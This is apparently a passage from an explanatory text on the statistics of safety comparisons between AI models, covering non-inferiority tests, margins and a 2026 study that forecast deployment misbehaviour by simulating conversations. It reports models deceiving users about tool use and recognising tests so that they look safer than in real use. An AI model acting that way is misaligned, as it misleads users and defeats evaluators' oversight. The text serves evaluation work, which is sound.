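The three-standard-deviation rule and the prediction interval both use the standard deviation of the earlier models' scores. An evaluator can't calculate it from a single reference model, because the sum of squared differences from the mean and the divisor, n − 1, are both zero. The prediction interval also uses the t distribution, which isn't defined for zero degrees of freedom.

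A second reference model makes the calculation possible but hardly useful. The 95 per cent prediction interval would extend 15.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the three-standard-deviation rule would have a false-alarm rate of about 25 per cent.

Running the reference model many times doesn't solve the problem, because its scores vary between runs only because of measurement error. Suppose a reference model with a true misbehaviour rate of 4 per cent takes ten tests of 10,000 prompts each. Its scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so the rule's limits will be about 0.6 points either side of the mean. If ordinary models' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.49 points, as in the earlier invented example, about 40 per cent of ordinary new models will fall outside those limits.

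With only one reference model, an evaluator therefore can't tell whether a new model is unusual. She can only compare the two models' scores on the same test to see whether the new one did worse. She doesn't need to know how much models ordinarily differ to make this comparison.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Suppose that the reference model misbehaves on 4.0 per cent of 1,000 prompts and the new model on 4.8 per cent of another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is

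√(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.048 × 0.952/1,000) = 0.0092

or 0.92 percentage points. The measured difference is 0.8 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it, from about −1.0 to +2.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the two models are not significantly different. The p-value is 0.38.

The test found no clear evidence that the new model is less safe than the old one, but this does not show that it is as safe. The interval also includes an increase of 2.6 points, so the test has not ruled out a 65 per cent rise in misbehaviour.

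Weak tests make this mistake more likely. If the true rate doubled from 4 to 8 per cent, a comparison using 100 prompts per model would fail to find a significant difference about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent of the time using 1,000 prompts. A developer that needed only to report "no significant difference" would have a reason to use the smaller test.

### The non-inferiority test

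In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator first fixes a margin, δ, which is the largest increase in misbehaviour she will accept. She then assumes that the new model is worse by at least δ, and rejects that assumption only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Medical researchers use this kind of test to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one.

If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the new model passes when

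d + 1.96 × SE < δ

The whole 95 per cent confidence interval must lie below the margin δ, so a model that is truly worse by δ or more has at most about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing.

The new model in the example fails the non-inferiority test with a margin of one point, because the upper end of its interval is 2.6, which is above the margin. The p-value is 0.41, which means that if the new model were truly one point worse, a result at least this favourable would occur about 41 per cent of the time.

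Failing the test doesn't show that the new model is worse by more than the margin. The evaluator may simply need more data. This table shows what would happen if the measured rates stayed at 4.0 and 4.8 per cent in larger tests:

| Prompts per model | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Significantly worse? | Within a one-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.0 to +2.6 | No | Not shown |
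| 10,000 | +0.2 to +1.4 | Yes | Not shown |
| 100,000 | +0.6 to +0.98 | Yes | Yes |

With 100,000 prompts, the new model is statistically significantly worse but still passes, because the evaluator has shown that the decline is smaller than the amount she decided to accept.

A developer may need many prompts to pass the test even when the new model is as safe as the old one. If both models have a true rate of 4 per cent, the new one has only about a 21 per cent chance of passing with 1,000 prompts per model. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 6,000 prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts would halve this number if the correlation between their answers were 0.5. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of prompts needed.

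Passing is harder still with several benchmarks, because the Code requires the new model to do no worse on each of them. A safe model with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent benchmarks has only an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten. The same requirement means an evaluator doesn't need Bonferroni's correction to limit false passes, because a model that is truly too much worse on one benchmark can pass overall only by passing that benchmark's test.

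### How to justify a margin

The margin depends on how much harm is acceptable, so statistics alone can't set it. The Code's condition that the new model must not materially increase the risk is the natural basis for choosing it. The margin should then be smaller than the smallest increase that would be material.

Medical researchers often start from the established drug's benefit over a placebo and require the new drug to keep at least half of it. Suppose a model without safety training misbehaved on 10 per cent of prompts and the reference model on 4 per cent. Training would have reduced misbehaviour by six percentage points, so the margin would be three. The new model in the example would pass, because its upper limit of 2.6 points is below the margin. But this margin could also let through a model that misbehaved on almost 7 per cent of prompts, which few users would consider similarly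 safe.

Another approach is to estimate the harm directly. If users put the model in situations like those in the test a million times a month, each extra percentage point in the incident rate means 10,000 more incidents a month. The developer can then decide how many would be acceptable, given how serious they are. This works only if the test resembles real use. For dangerous capabilities, the link between test results and harm is even weaker, and METR notes that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

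Rare behaviours need a margin expressed as a ratio. If a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 responses, a margin of one percentage point would allow a fifty-fold increase. An evaluator could instead require the new model's rate to be less than double the earlier model's. If the two models were equally safe, she would need roughly 160,000 responses from each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this.

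Whatever the method, the evaluator should fix the margin before she sees the new model's results. In the example, an evaluator who waited could pass the new model by choosing a margin of 2.7 points. She should also choose the reference model in advance. If five earlier models each had a true rate of 4 per cent and answered 1,000 prompts, the highest of their measured scores would average about 4.7 per cent. A developer that used that score as its reference would gain about 0.7 points by luck.

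### When each model becomes the next reference

Small permitted declines can add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 prompts per model and a margin of one percentage point. If the true rate rises from 4.0 per cent in one model to 4.3 per cent in the next, the new model has about a 70 per cent chance of passing. Ten such increases would bring the rate to 7.0 per cent. Medical statisticians call the same problem "biocreep" when each slightly inferior drug becomes the standard for the next.

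The Code partly protects against this by also requiring developers to compare each model with risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that they define in advance. These tiers stay the same when the reference model changes. But a tier may be too broad to reveal a gradual decline, and developers don't have to compare the new model with the first reference model in the series.

It is also unclear whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can become a reference model itself. A later reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, while a similarly safe model may have skipped parts of it. If regulators read this requirement strictly, the developer would have to keep returning to a fully assessed model, and the series could not continue for long.

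An evaluator can prevent the drift by comparing every new model with the original reference and applying one margin to the total decline. She should test the two models directly rather than add up the measured changes between successive models. If each of five successive comparisons used fresh prompts and had a standard error of 0.92 points, their sum would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for a direct comparison. She would need continued access to the old model and a test that still suits both.

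Another solution is to set a fixed ceiling. If the highest acceptable rate is 5 per cent, the evaluator can ignore the reference model and check whether the upper limit of the new model's interval is below 5 per cent. In the example, the new model's 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.5 to 6.1 per cent, so 1,000 prompts are too few to show that it meets the ceiling.

### Do comparisons made before release hold afterwards?

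A non-inferiority test accounts for chance in which prompts the evaluator sampled, but not for differences between the test and real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied these differences at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared predictions with what happened after release for the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

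Their method, deployment simulation, starts with real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader then checks the responses for misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about using a tool. The share of bad responses is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the result with the forecast. They used about 1.3 million conversations.

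They also tested a more conventional method called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine categories of forbidden content, so three changes of model gave 27 cases in which to predict whether misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Changes from one model to the next | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
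|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The figures of 92 and 54 per cent are less decisive than they look. They leave out small changes, which are harder to predict, and nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where every model scored zero, so the test could not predict a direction. Over all 27 changes, only the simulation was right six times and only the conventional test was right twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

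The results show that whether a model counts as safer than its predecessor can depend on the test. GPT-5.1 failed 4.1 per cent of Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8 per cent for GPT-5, but in real use the failure rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. A developer relying on Challenging Prompts, the conventional test, would have wrongly concluded that the new model was less safe.

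The opposite error, judging a less safe model to be safer, is more dangerous. Before GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, both methods predicted that it would produce less forbidden sexual content. The failure rate on Challenging Prompts fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent, and the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 responses. After release, the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Testing more prompts of the same kind might only have made the evaluator more confident that the new model was safer.

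Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a revised set in April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release.

In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rate better than assuming it would match GPT-5.2's. But it did no better on the average score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better forecast in eight of 11.

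The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment to find the source of such errors. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools worked, rather than from using an older model's conversations. An error like this would partly cancel in a comparison if it affected both models equally, but not if the new model used the tools differently.

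Conventional tests are also easy for models to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional evaluation transcripts as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a new model recognises tests more often than the reference model does, it may look safer on a conventional test without being safer in use.

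The real rates also show why the choice of reference model matters. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 39.0 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 11.4 for GPT-5. On this measure, GPT-5.4 would seem similarly safe if the reference model were GPT-5.1, but not if it were GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.

Outside researchers can run a rougher version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. This version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64 per cent of the time. It could help check a developer's claim that a new model is similarly safe, but only for fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Rare catastrophes are among the main risks the Code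 is meant to control.
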